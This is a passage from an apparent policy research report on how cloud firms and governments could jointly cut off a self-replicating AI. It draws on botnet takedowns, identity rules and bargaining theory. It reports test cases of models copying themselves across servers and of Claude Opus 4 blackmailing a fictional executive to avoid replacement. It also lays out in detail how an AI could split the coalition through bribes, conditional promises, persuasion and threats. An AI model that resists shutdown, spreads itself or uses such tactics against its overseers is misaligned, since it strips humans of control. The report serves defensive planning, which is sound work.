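| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Stronger models have since replaced the best of these. The small Qwen3.6-27B, copying its own weights, also succeeded in 33% of runs. In another test, after one instruction, it spread through three further servers, with each new copy attacking the next server. But each server had one easily exploited weakness and no defences, and the researchers had told the model where to find that weakness.

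In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap devices in Anthropic's October 2026 experiments. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, spread to all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, based on past rates of improvement.

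Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The test software had started the AI programs, their instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. These are fair criticisms of any claim that such an AI could spread today. They matter less to the forecast, which is based on how fast small models are improving. Still, success against machines without passwords is weak evidence of how models would do against protected devices.

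*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of this research, rated the case for autonomous replication as speculative and the evidence as conflicting. It considered only two studies, RepliBench and one in which a model already had access to the target machine, both from 2025. The 2026 experiments largely settle the disagreement about copying, since models now do it end to end. The review's other criticism still holds, because none of these tests shows an AI earning its own money, escaping notice and growing against real defences.

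### Checks on cloud customers

The most developed countermeasure is to make cloud firms identify their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American firms that rent out computing to verify the identity of foreign customers. The firms would also have to report foreign customers' transactions that could lead to the training of large AI models with potential for malicious use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) adds that the rule would extend to foreign resellers and let the Commerce Secretary restrict customers from particular countries. Slack, Duffy and colleagues write in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of covered services is broad enough to include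 some network services.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, records the text of a rule on identity checks for cloud customers that had not taken effect as of March 2025. Even in force, the rule would miss much of what a coalition would care about. It covers American providers and their resellers, so an independent cloud firm in Malaysia or the Emirates could ignore it. It doesn't require checks on American customers, and the AI reports it requires concern training, so a customer who only ran copies of a finished model would not trigger one. Identity checks would help most when investigators already had the name of a person or company acting for the AI, because every firm could then search its records for that name.

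### Watching the work and listing the providers

Cloud firms could also monitor what their machines are doing. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged monitoring at the level of a data centre technically ready, but monitoring through software or features built into chips much less so. Deciding what counts as suspicious is harder. Air and colleagues note that a spreading AI would move very large files and start new model servers, which legitimate AI companies do every day. Detection would be much easier if the AI's developer told cloud firms which model to look for. Customers who pay for confidentiality may resist such searches, and the proposed Commerce rule would not require cloud firms to make them.

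A coalition could also blacklist providers that kept serving the AI. Governments can already do this through sanctions. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company that they accused of serving the ransomware group LockBit. Spamhaus, a private non-profit that tracks spam and malware, publishes a list of network addresses whose traffic it advises everyone to refuse, although no operator has to follow it. A blacklist would do little to a provider that already had its machines and sold mainly to customers at home.

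None of these measures reaches hijacked or privately owned machines, whose owners aren't selling anything to the AI. Barnett and colleagues gave monitoring of consumer hardware their lowest readiness rating, meaning that not even a working prototype existed. Anthropic recommends making cheap household devices harder to break into while preparing for a world in which such AI systems are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Larger models are easier to trace because they need data-centre chips, and Barnett and colleagues think chipmakers and distributors could already track where those go.

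## What botnet takedowns show

Police forces and security companies have long worked to take down botnets, which are networks of infected computers that one person or gang controls from a distance, usually without the owners noticing. Gangs use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic, and they rent them to other criminals. In a takedown, defenders try to break the gang's control of the whole network at once. They need help from hosting companies, network operators and courts in several countries, so a takedown is the nearest thing to a joint cut-off that anyone carries out regularly.

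### How a takedown works

In the simplest botnet design, an infected computer must contact control servers to get its orders. It finds them by looking up domain names written into the malicious software (malware). Defenders map the servers and their backups by infecting some of their own computers and watching which names and addresses the malware contacts.

They then need legal authority wherever there is a server or a domain registry, the organisation that keeps the official list of domain names with a particular ending, such as .com or .de. The police can ask a judge for warrants, or a company such as Microsoft can sue the unknown operators and ask the court to hand over their domains. The countries involved try to act on the same day, because a gang that keeps a few servers can use them to direct its infected machines to new servers.

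On the day of a takedown, police seize the gang's servers, and the registries point its domain names at a sinkhole, a server that the defenders run. The infected machines now report to the sinkhole, which can't harm them and records their addresses. Internet providers and public websites use these records to warn the owners, who still have to clean their own computers.

Gangs have developed two main defences. Some malware calculates a new list of domain names every day, so the gang can regain control by registering any one of them. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another, which leaves no central server to seize.

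### Takedowns from 2009 to 2026

| Target | Who acted | Preparation | Legal basis | Immediate effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Microsoft, security firms, researchers, registries in over 100 countries | Two weeks, then about three more for a new version | Mostly voluntary | Blocked nearly all the domains it used | Author gave up, but many machines stayed infected |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | Microsoft and other firms, with US Cyber Command acting separately | Years of tracking | US civil court order | 120 of 128 known servers disabled | Kept running until early 2022 |
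| Emotet, January 2021 | Eight countries | Two years | Criminal investigations | Police controlled the network | Back after ten months |
| Lumma Stealer, May 2025 | Microsoft, other firms, US, European and Japanese authorities | Nearly a year of tracking | US civil court order and warrants | About 2,300 domains lost | Near its old level within about two months |
| Amadey and StealC, June 2026 | Five countries, Microsoft and other firms | Part of an operation begun in 2024 | Criminal investigations | Over 100 servers and domains lost | Police took 102 more StealC servers in November |
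| Sality, August 2026 | Four countries and two private partners | Years | Police operation led by the US | Infected machines redirected | Too recent to judge |

The TrickBot gang, which stole banking details and helped to spread ransomware, survived a takedown attempt by Microsoft and its partners, replacing its servers almost as fast as Microsoft could find them. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft disable the network's addresses after the company argued, among other things, that the gang had infringed its copyright. By Microsoft's count, it and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had found and, within days, 58 of the 59 that the gang added.

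A year later TrickBot, which Microsoft had failed to finish off, helped to revive Emotet, a botnet that police had thoroughly dismantled. Emotet's operators broke into computers and sold the access to other gangs. DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) described a two-year investigation in eight countries. Eurojust and Europol, the European Union's agencies for prosecutors and police, coordinated the work, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The police took over the servers and, as The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’* explained, redirected the infected machines to their own. They also sent those machines a program that removed Emotet in April 2021. That November, researchers saw TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet on computers it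 still controlled, and by January 2022 the security firm Check Point ranked Emotet as the most common malware in the world.

On 19 May 2025, the US Justice Department seized two domains from the operators of Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the department seized those on 21 May. The security firm Trend Micro found that the number of accounts under attack had returned to roughly its usual level by July.

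Operation Endgame, which European police and their American partners began in May 2024, tries to prevent this kind of recovery through repeated takedowns. In May 2025, authorities took down more than 300 servers and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) reports that ten countries took part in the next round that November. By then DanaBot, one of the earlier targets, had resurfaced, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

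In June 2026 the partners also began to attack tools that depend on one another. According to the Operation Endgame website, Amadey gets into a computer and StealC then takes the passwords, so Microsoft and the police targeted both together. The Dutch police (Politie) reported in *Operation Endgame* that they had found more than 20 million stolen logins. The same month, investigators removed another piece of malware from 15,000 websites that were spreading it, according to Palmer (2026) in *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang*.

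Police had to act against StealC again in November, five months after their June operation. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains, including the 102 servers tied to StealC. The police may have missed some of these 102 servers in June, and the gang may have added others since. The November operation also shut down much of Gootloader, which had caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026) explains that Gootloader had long escaped the Dutch police because its operators kept changing their complicated methods.

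Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that once gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, took years to disrupt (*Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Its case shows that defenders can sinkhole a network that has no central servers if they have enough time to prepare.

### What rivals achieved against Conficker

The Conficker group did most of its work without a court order, and no government was in charge of it. Its members included antivirus companies competing for customers and researchers competing for credit. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, is based on interviews with 15 members, who also reviewed the draft, so its favourable verdict partly reflects their own views.

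Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, because millions of people had not installed the update. Machines infected with its first versions calculated 250 domain names a day and tried them all, looking for new instructions. Researchers worked out the calculation and could list the names in advance. Defenders could register each name before Conficker's unknown author did, but this cost money. The security firm FireEye had recently done the same against a spam botnet called Srizbi and held it for about two weeks, until the money ran out and the gang behind it regained control.

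The start was easier because only three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, ran the registries for all five domain endings that Conficker's first version used. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's system of names, agreed to waive its registration fees, which it had never done before. The group set up an email list on 28 January 2009, met in Atlanta a week later and announced itself on 12 February. By then it had registered every name Conficker would use for the next ten days.

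Conficker's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread across more than 100 country-code domains. The group had less than three weeks to win over the registries that ran them, and ICANN had never tried to contact them all in an emergency. Some said their national rules forbade blocking the names, and some wanted a court order before touching a name that already had an owner. One accused ICANN of threatening it. But the vast majority cooperated. The Chinese authorities, whom the group had expected to be difficult, agreed soon after a public holiday. However, they kept their own sinkhole data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused friction. On 1 April the group blocked every name.

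This was a weakest-link problem, because the group had to block 50,000 names a day and the author needed only one. If each of 110 national registries independently made a mistake on one day in 1,000, at least one of them would make a mistake on about one day in ten. Each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single missed name would have reached about 1% of those machines. But the machines could also pass updates directly to one another, so reaching even 1% might have been enough to start spreading an update.

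In March, the group mistakenly left two names unregistered while the older versions were still trying their full lists every day, which helped the new version spread. In all, nearly a million machines moved to the new version despite the group's efforts. A week after 1 April, the author used the machine-to-machine channel, which the group could not block through the registries, to install software that sent spam and sold fake antivirus protection.

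Most members still thought they had prevented a serious attack. They may be right, but Conficker's author didn't seem to try very hard, and nobody knows what the worm was for. The author may have abandoned a larger plan because of the publicity, or may never have had one.

The cooperation itself is better established. Rival companies shared data once they had a neutral server for it, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and agreed rules about access. Deciding by consensus kept competitors from feeling overruled. These arrangements suited people who mostly knew one another already, and they worked less well as the email list grew to at least 300 people. Some members worried that Conficker's author was reading the list. Others resented colleagues who talked to the press after agreeing not to.

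Most members were volunteers with other full-time jobs, and nobody could give them orders. Many told The Rendon Group that they should have prepared for a longer fight, and several described exhaustion. They had little help from the US government, whose contribution one member described as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". The members never agreed on how their work should end, and some national registries eventually said they would stop blocking domain names, partly because of the cost.

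The group did worst at cleaning infected computers. A year after Conficker appeared, between five and thirteen million machines still had its early versions. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million were still infected six years after the sinkholing, long after the attackers had abandoned them.

### How long the effect lasts

The largest measurement concerns spam, much of which comes from botnets. In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues studied 127 billion spam messages sent from 260 internet providers' networks over a decade. The share of a provider's customers sending spam sometimes changed several hundredfold in a week, so a drop after a takedown could easily be chance. To account for this, they modelled how spam normally varied and tested each takedown against the model. Most takedowns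 reduced spam for only a few weeks, though a few had a lasting effect. Some that reduced spam worldwide increased it in particular countries. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier work by Edwards's team as finding that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and that those in which police seized equipment worked best in the long run.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same figure for a different criminal trade, websites that sell attacks that flood a target with traffic. American authorities seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest sites in December 2022, and 13 more in May 2023. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, for at most about six weeks. Part of that drop may be due to Christmas, when attacks often decline. The second wave had almost no measurable effect, and every site it hit came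 back, typically within two days.

These six-week figures measure the amount of crime, which can recover because other criminals take over the customers. A coalition would care more about whether one particular AI came back. The study by Vu and colleagues is more encouraging on that point, since 23 of the 48 sites seized in the first wave never returned, and those that did had 80–90% fewer visitors. The comparison is still imperfect, because a website needs customers to find it again and an AI may not.

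A takedown can also provoke a gang into doing more. Ife and colleagues used download records from 12 million computers to follow three malware operations for a year after police acted against them in late 2015. The gang behind one, Dridex, increased its activity during the takedown and used servers in up to 35 countries. Upatre's downloads fell sharply after arrests in a related case, and months later its operators moved to a new set of domains. Dorkbot's activity fluctuated so much that the researchers could not tell whether the takedown had any effect.

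Mozi is the most worrying case, because it has outlasted both a takedown and its own operators. The peer-to-peer botnet infects routers, video recorders and other cheap devices, each of which stores a copy of the malware and a list of up to 128 other infected devices. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, used Mozi's update system to send out a program that removed the malware. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day nearly two years later, compared with about 17,000 in 2022. Mozi keeps spreading through the same old security flaws, although nobody seems to maintain it.

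### How far an AI resembles a botnet

These cases are good evidence that competitors can cooperate against a common danger and that courts and police in eight or nine countries can act in the same week. But refusing service cost very little in these cases. A registry that blocked a Conficker domain name gave up a few dollars for a name that almost nobody else wanted, and some registries still grew tired of the cost. A cloud firm that stopped serving a large AI developer would give up far more.

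Botnets also have almost nobody to defend them. Microsoft sued unidentified operators who had good reason to stay away from court, so no lawyer argued against the orders. No hospital relied on Emotet, and no government would have lost a technological lead when it went down. If the suspect AI belonged to a large company, that company could appear in court the same day, backed by customers who wanted the service kept on. The closest a botnet gang comes to such support is a government that refuses to arrest its members, as Russia's often has.

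The police investigated Emotet for two years without its operators finding out, and Sality took longer. A coalition facing a suspect AI might have to start from nothing while the AI was already acting. The gangs took between a day and ten months to recover, partly because people had to rent servers, write code and win back customers. Software that could do this work itself might recover much faster.

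The comparison is also limited because a takedown cuts the link between a gang and its machines, and most malware does little new harm without instructions. An AI copy with its own weights needs no instructions, so seizing a control server would leave it running. It would resemble Mozi more than Emotet, but unlike Mozi, which only repeats old attacks, it could choose new targets and change its methods.

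An AI would have a harder time finding machines, however. Mozi can live on a router, but a strong model needs several expensive chips, and those have far fewer owners to warn than infected Windows computers did. Most of those owners are businesses with staff who can respond to a warning. An AI could still hide its location by buying access to other people's devices, which criminals already sell. In March 2026, authorities from eight countries acted against a website that allegedly offered criminals internet connections in 102 countries through infected devices, according to Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026).

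The procedure fits situation B best, where the AI runs on known hardware. Police with a warrant could seize the machines that hold the weights, which would stop those copies, whereas seizing a gang's servers leaves the malware on every infected computer. In situation C, with copies in many unknown places, a sinkhole would not help defenders find them. A sinkhole reveals infected machines when they connect to it for instructions, and independent copies of an AI would not need instructions from a server.

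## How an AI could split the coalition against it

Police usually take a botnet gang by surprise, so the gang has no chance to offer anyone a better deal. A suspect AI might expect its suppliers to cut it off and approach them one at a time, giving a few of them a reason to keep serving it. Economists call this tactic divide and conquer and have studied it mostly in markets where a seller wants to keep a rival out.

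### Buying a few to defeat the rest

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a hypothetical monopoly with 100 customers and a rival that needs 15 of them to produce cheaply enough to compete. If 86 customers promise to buy only from the monopoly, the rival stays away and all 100 go on paying the monopoly's price. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the promises may cost the monopoly almost nothing.

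Economists at the University of Chicago had argued that such a scheme could not be profitable, because customers lose more from a monopoly than the monopoly gains. Rasmusen and colleagues answered with a second example, in which the monopoly earns 10 from each of 100 customers, each customer loses 14, and the monopoly needs 90 promises. Buying all 90 would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But if it approaches the customers publicly, one after another, and pays the first 70 of them 14 each, it needs only 20 more. Everyone can see that it would spend 280 on those 20 to earn 300 from the 30 customers left. Those 30 therefore expect the rival to be shut out whether or not they sign, so they sign for nothing and the scheme costs 980.

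Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in 2000 that a monopoly that can offer its customers different terms doesn't need each of them to expect the others to sign. It pays some of them enough to sign whatever the others do, and the rest then gain nothing by refusing. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, found that the effect of banning unequal offers depends on whether people become more or less eager to deal as others do. Suppliers in an assurance game become more eager, since refusing is pointless once another supplier is serving the AI.

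The AI's task is easier than the monopoly's, because in a layer where any one supplier could meet all its needs, it has to win over only one. Suppose again that twenty cloud firms serve a suspect AI and that refusing costs each of them 10. Unless it is cut off, the AI will do 100 of harm to each of nineteen firms and 15 to the twentieth. A successful cut-off would therefore leave each of the nineteen 90 better off and the twentieth 5 better off, so all twenty would join if they expected it to work. But if the AI pays the twentieth firm 6 to keep serving it, that firm ends up 1 better off than under the cut-off, and the other nineteen lose the 1,710 they would have gained between them. Since their refusal can no longer stop the AI, they keep serving it too, without being paid extra.

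*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) shows whom a buyer should approach first when everybody shares the result. The cheapest scheme starts with whoever values that result least, regardless of how much they contribute to it. Someone buying votes, for example, would begin with voters who are poor or care little who wins. An AI would therefore do best to start with a supplier that is short of cash and not much exposed to the harm. A large shareholder in the AI's developer might also be cheap to win over, because refusing the AI's offer would already cost it so much.

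### How the others could outbid the AI

The nineteen other firms have a lot to lose if the twentieth leaves, so they could pay it to stay. If each promised it 1, it would gain 24 from a successful cut-off, and the AI would have to offer more than that. But the nineteen would have to cooperate again to do this. If the AI offered 50, any one of them could promise the twentieth firm 46, which would raise its gain from 5 to 51. The firm that paid would still come out 44 ahead, but each would prefer that another firm paid. If the AI offered more than 95, no firm would pay the whole difference alone.

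Protecting the twentieth firm against an offer of 200 doesn't help the coalition if the AI can break it by paying another firm 91. The price of breaking the coalition depends on what its members have arranged with each other and on who can respond last.

| What the coalition has arranged | What the AI must pay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 5 |
| Members share their gains equally, on terms fixed in advance | Just over 85.75 |
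| Members can answer each offer with the whole of their joint gain | Just over 1,715 |

In the second row, the total gain of 1,715 comes to 85.75 per member, so the AI can split the coalition with a twentieth of that total. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) offers a partial remedy, based on a model of vote buying in legislatures. If a rival always gets a last chance to break up a majority, buying more votes than necessary can be cheaper than buying a bare majority, because the rival then has to win back several. A coalition can copy this only if no supplier could meet all the AI's needs alone, since otherwise a single defection could end the cutoff.

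The AI might even split the coalition by promising large payments it never has to make. In *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004), a developer wants three neighbours to sell their shared green, which would hurt all of them, and the sale needs two votes. She promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. Each neighbour does better by voting yes whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays only three pennies.

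Suppose each of twenty cloud firms would gain 90 if they all cut the AI off. The AI promises 91 to any firm that turns out to be the only one still serving it. A firm that expects the other nineteen to refuse will serve, because 91 is more than 90. A firm that expects at least one other to serve will also serve, because doing so saves it 10. All twenty therefore serve, and the AI pays nothing because no firm is the only one serving it.

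Dal Bó shows that the trick works under any voting rule short of unanimity. It stops being free if the voters can make binding agreements, if voting the buyer's way harms each of them personally, or if the buyer can't make a payment depend on how everyone else voted. A coalition could use all three defences by signing contracts, having regulators punish defectors and keeping its list of refusals secret. But secrecy would make it harder for the coalition to recover from failure, because groups recover more easily when members can see what the others are doing.

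### Rulers and allied states

In 2004, Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier used a similar promise to explain how rulers who plunder their countries stay in power. Two groups could depose the ruler by acting together. If one proposed it, the ruler would tax that group heavily and give the money to the other, which would then have no reason to join. Both groups foresee this, so neither proposes it and the ruler never has to pay. The tactic works best for rulers with money from outside, such as foreign aid or oil, and against short-sighted opponents. An AI couldn't tax anyone, but its operator could do something similar by moving its account from the first cloud firm that refused service to one that still provided it.

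The political scientist Timothy Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, calls a state's attempt to split or prevent an opposing coalition a wedge strategy. Crawford thinks the kind most likely to matter is selective accommodation, which means making concessions to one possible enemy to keep it away from the others. In the summer of 1939, for example, Britain and France were negotiating an alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany. Germany offered Stalin a share of Poland and the Baltic region, which Britain and France could not, and Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact on 23 August. Nine days later Germany invaded Poland, and Britain and France went to war without Soviet help.

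Attempts to split a coalition often fail. Of the eight cases in Crawford's *The Power to Divide*, four succeeded and four failed, though Crawford chose them for comparison, so they don't give a success rate. Defenders can also use the tactic. *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* (Crawford, 2008) examines how Spain stayed out of the war, although joining Germany might have won it Gibraltar and parts of Morocco. A coalition might likewise make concessions to a government considering sheltering the AI.

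### What an AI could offer or threaten

The simplest way for an AI to split the coalition would be to pay a member to keep supplying it. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, a worker on an odd-jobs website solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, after the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. This is weak evidence that a cloud firm would risk prosecution for money, because the job was tiny and the worker didn't know the request came from an AI. However, an offer made in the name of the AI's operator could look to the firm like an ordinary long-term contract.

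An AI could also split the coalition by providing services that people don't want to lose. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The protests delayed the removal by only six months. OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026 despite new protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o's users also had a newer model to move to, while a hospital that had built its records system around a suspect AI might have no replacement.

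Crawford argues that coercion tends to push opponents closer together, which would make threats riskier for the AI. Yasuhiro Izumikawa, who studies the same strategies, replies that there are enough historical counterexamples to doubt this. Models can make threats. In simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96% of runs in which the executive planned to replace it. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. In neither case did a model threaten a real person on its own initiative.

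Disputing the evidence may be the AI's easiest way to split the coalition, because doubt already discourages suppliers from refusing to serve it. Chatbots have shifted political views in experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe another study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

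The best comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds. The AI moved them about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. They moved participants 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did.

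Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. A supplier could therefore reduce an AI's advantage by insisting on short written submissions and taking time to consider them, though an emergency may not allow that. The AI's lead was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, as a cloud firm's security staff probably would.

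Even a small shift could change a supplier's decision. In the earlier twenty-firm layer, a supplier refused only if it put the chance of danger above about 27%, so an AI could prevent a refusal by persuading the supplier to lower its estimate from 30% to 25%. However, the experiments measured shifts in points on an agreement scale, not in probabilities, and participants stood to lose nothing by being wrong.

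Appeals to users would work differently, because the AI would be asking people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which models asked people to sign real petitions. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, so an AI with many devoted users might quickly produce a large protest. But the participants were paid to talk to the AI, and signing a petition takes very little effort.

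Concern for the AI's welfare could also lead some people to oppose a cut-off. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, found it a lawyer and went to the press. Google dismissed him. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, one in five American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, partly in case their interests matter morally. Preserving the weights lets a company switch a model off without destroying it, which might make a cut-off easier to accept. But the same concern could make an engineer hesitate during an emergency, and one engineer with the right access may be enough to delay the cut-off.

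### What limits the tactic

An AI would have trouble making its promises believable. Dal Bó assumes that the briber keeps its word, perhaps because it will face many more committees and wants a good reputation. A suspect AI has no such reputation and no legal standing to sign a contract, and it would have little reason to pay once it had escaped the cut-off. Hitler broke his pact with Stalin after 22 months by invading the Soviet Union. Paying in advance would avoid this problem, but the supplier could then take the money and cut the AI off anyway.

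Offering a bribe also exposes the AI. If a firm would lose 100 to a dangerous AI, puts the chance of danger at 0.3, and would spend 10 on the cut-off, it expects to gain 20 from a successful one. A bribe from the AI itself would all but prove the danger. The firm's expected gain would then rise to nearly 90, and so would the bribe needed to keep it from joining. An offer made through the operator would reveal much less.

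Each time the AI offers a supplier a bribe, it also risks being reported to the coalition. Suppose each supplier accepts a bribe with probability 0.1, reports it with probability 0.3 and otherwise ignores it. An AI that asks one supplier after another then has a 25% chance of getting an acceptance before anyone reports it. If a reward for reporting doubled the probability of a report to 0.6, the AI's chance would fall to 14%.

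The coalition should probably keep reports of the AI's bribe offers private at first. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) shows that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when everyone sees them. Such offers do not arise in equilibrium when they are secret and a person who gets an unexpected one doesn't assume that others have too. Publicizing a bribe could therefore harm the coalition more than the bribe itself. Secrecy doesn't help if the AI needs only one supplier.

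Communication among coalition members helps only under some conditions. In a laboratory version of the monopoly game, Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* (2009) found that communication between buyers made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. When the seller could offer different terms, communication led the seller to divide and conquer. In a 2000 reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen and colleagues stressed that exclusion is normally too expensive, but works when the victims expect it to succeed and can't coordinate.

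A government could change what suppliers expect by reversing Dal Bó's trick. It could promise slightly more than 10 to every supplier that refuses to serve the AI, payable only if the cut-off fails. Refusing is then better than serving, whatever the others do, so all twenty refuse, the cut-off works and the government pays nothing. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed this arrangement for funding public goods. If the AI had made believable promises of its own, the government would have to offer more, but courts can enforce the government's promises.

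### Whether a settlement would suit both sides

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because both sides lose something in a war, there should usually be a bargain they both prefer to fighting. Matthew Barnett of the AI company Mechanize applies this reasoning to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, and expects them to negotiate more often than attack.

Suppose the coalition and the AI are contesting something worth 100, a cut-off would succeed with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 in the attempt whether or not it succeeded. The coalition can then expect 50 from an attempt, and the AI can expect 30. Any agreement that gives the AI between 30 and 50 of the 100 is better for both than an attempt.

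Fearon identified three reasons why such bargains fail: the sides may misjudge each other's strength, be unable to commit to a deal, or be unable to divide what they are fighting over. Commitment looks like the main problem here. If the AI grows stronger, so that a cut-off a year later would succeed with probability 0.3, it can then expect 60 from a fight. It will demand at least that much, leaving the coalition with 40 at most. The coalition can expect 50 from attempting the cut-off now, so it does better to act now unless something can hold the AI to the original terms.

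The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and enforce contracts, so that they gain more from peaceful trade than from conflict. These rights would make a settlement easier to rely on. They would also make an AI's offers to individual suppliers more believable, unless the law refused to enforce deals made to defeat a cut-off.

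In the twenty-firm example, a private deal costs the AI 6 and leaves nineteen firms 1,710 worse off, but a single negotiator acting for all twenty could demand compensation for everyone. Members could agree to refuse separate talks even before deciding whether to negotiate with the AI.

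## Time to organise against time to move

While suppliers negotiate with a suspect AI or argue about whether to refuse to supply it, the AI can move to other machines. The delay matters more the longer it lasts and the faster the AI can spread.

### From the first sign to a confirmed stop

A cut-off goes through seven stages. The table gives each an invented duration, and together they take 14 days.

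| Stage | What has to happen | Assumed days |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Somebody notices odd activity and takes it seriously | 4 |
| Attribute | Investigators work out which AI is responsible and where it runs | 3 |
| Convince | Suppliers and governments accept the evidence | 3 |
| Decide | Their leaders choose to refuse | 1 |
| Order | The instruction reaches the staff who hold the controls | 1 |
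| Carry out | Those staff close accounts, network links or power | 1 |
| Verify | Investigators check that no copy is still running | 1 |

Suppose the number of copies doubles every d hours. After a response time of T hours, there are 2^(T/d) times as many copies as at the start. If the number doubles every day, after 14 days there are 2^14, or 16,384, times as many.

| Copies double every | Growth after 2 days | After 7 days | After 14 days |
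|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4-fold | 128-fold | 16,384-fold |
| 3 days | 1.6-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Week | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |

If the AI's copies double every day, saving a day at any stage halves the number the coalition has to deal with. Detection is a good place to save that day, because a firm can improve its monitoring without anyone else's agreement.

A coalition that needs more suppliers to act also takes longer, because it has to wait for the slowest. If twenty suppliers each take a day on average, and their times are independent and exponentially distributed, the last one finishes after an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 days, or about 3.6 days. The extra 2.6 days would let the AI grow about sixfold.

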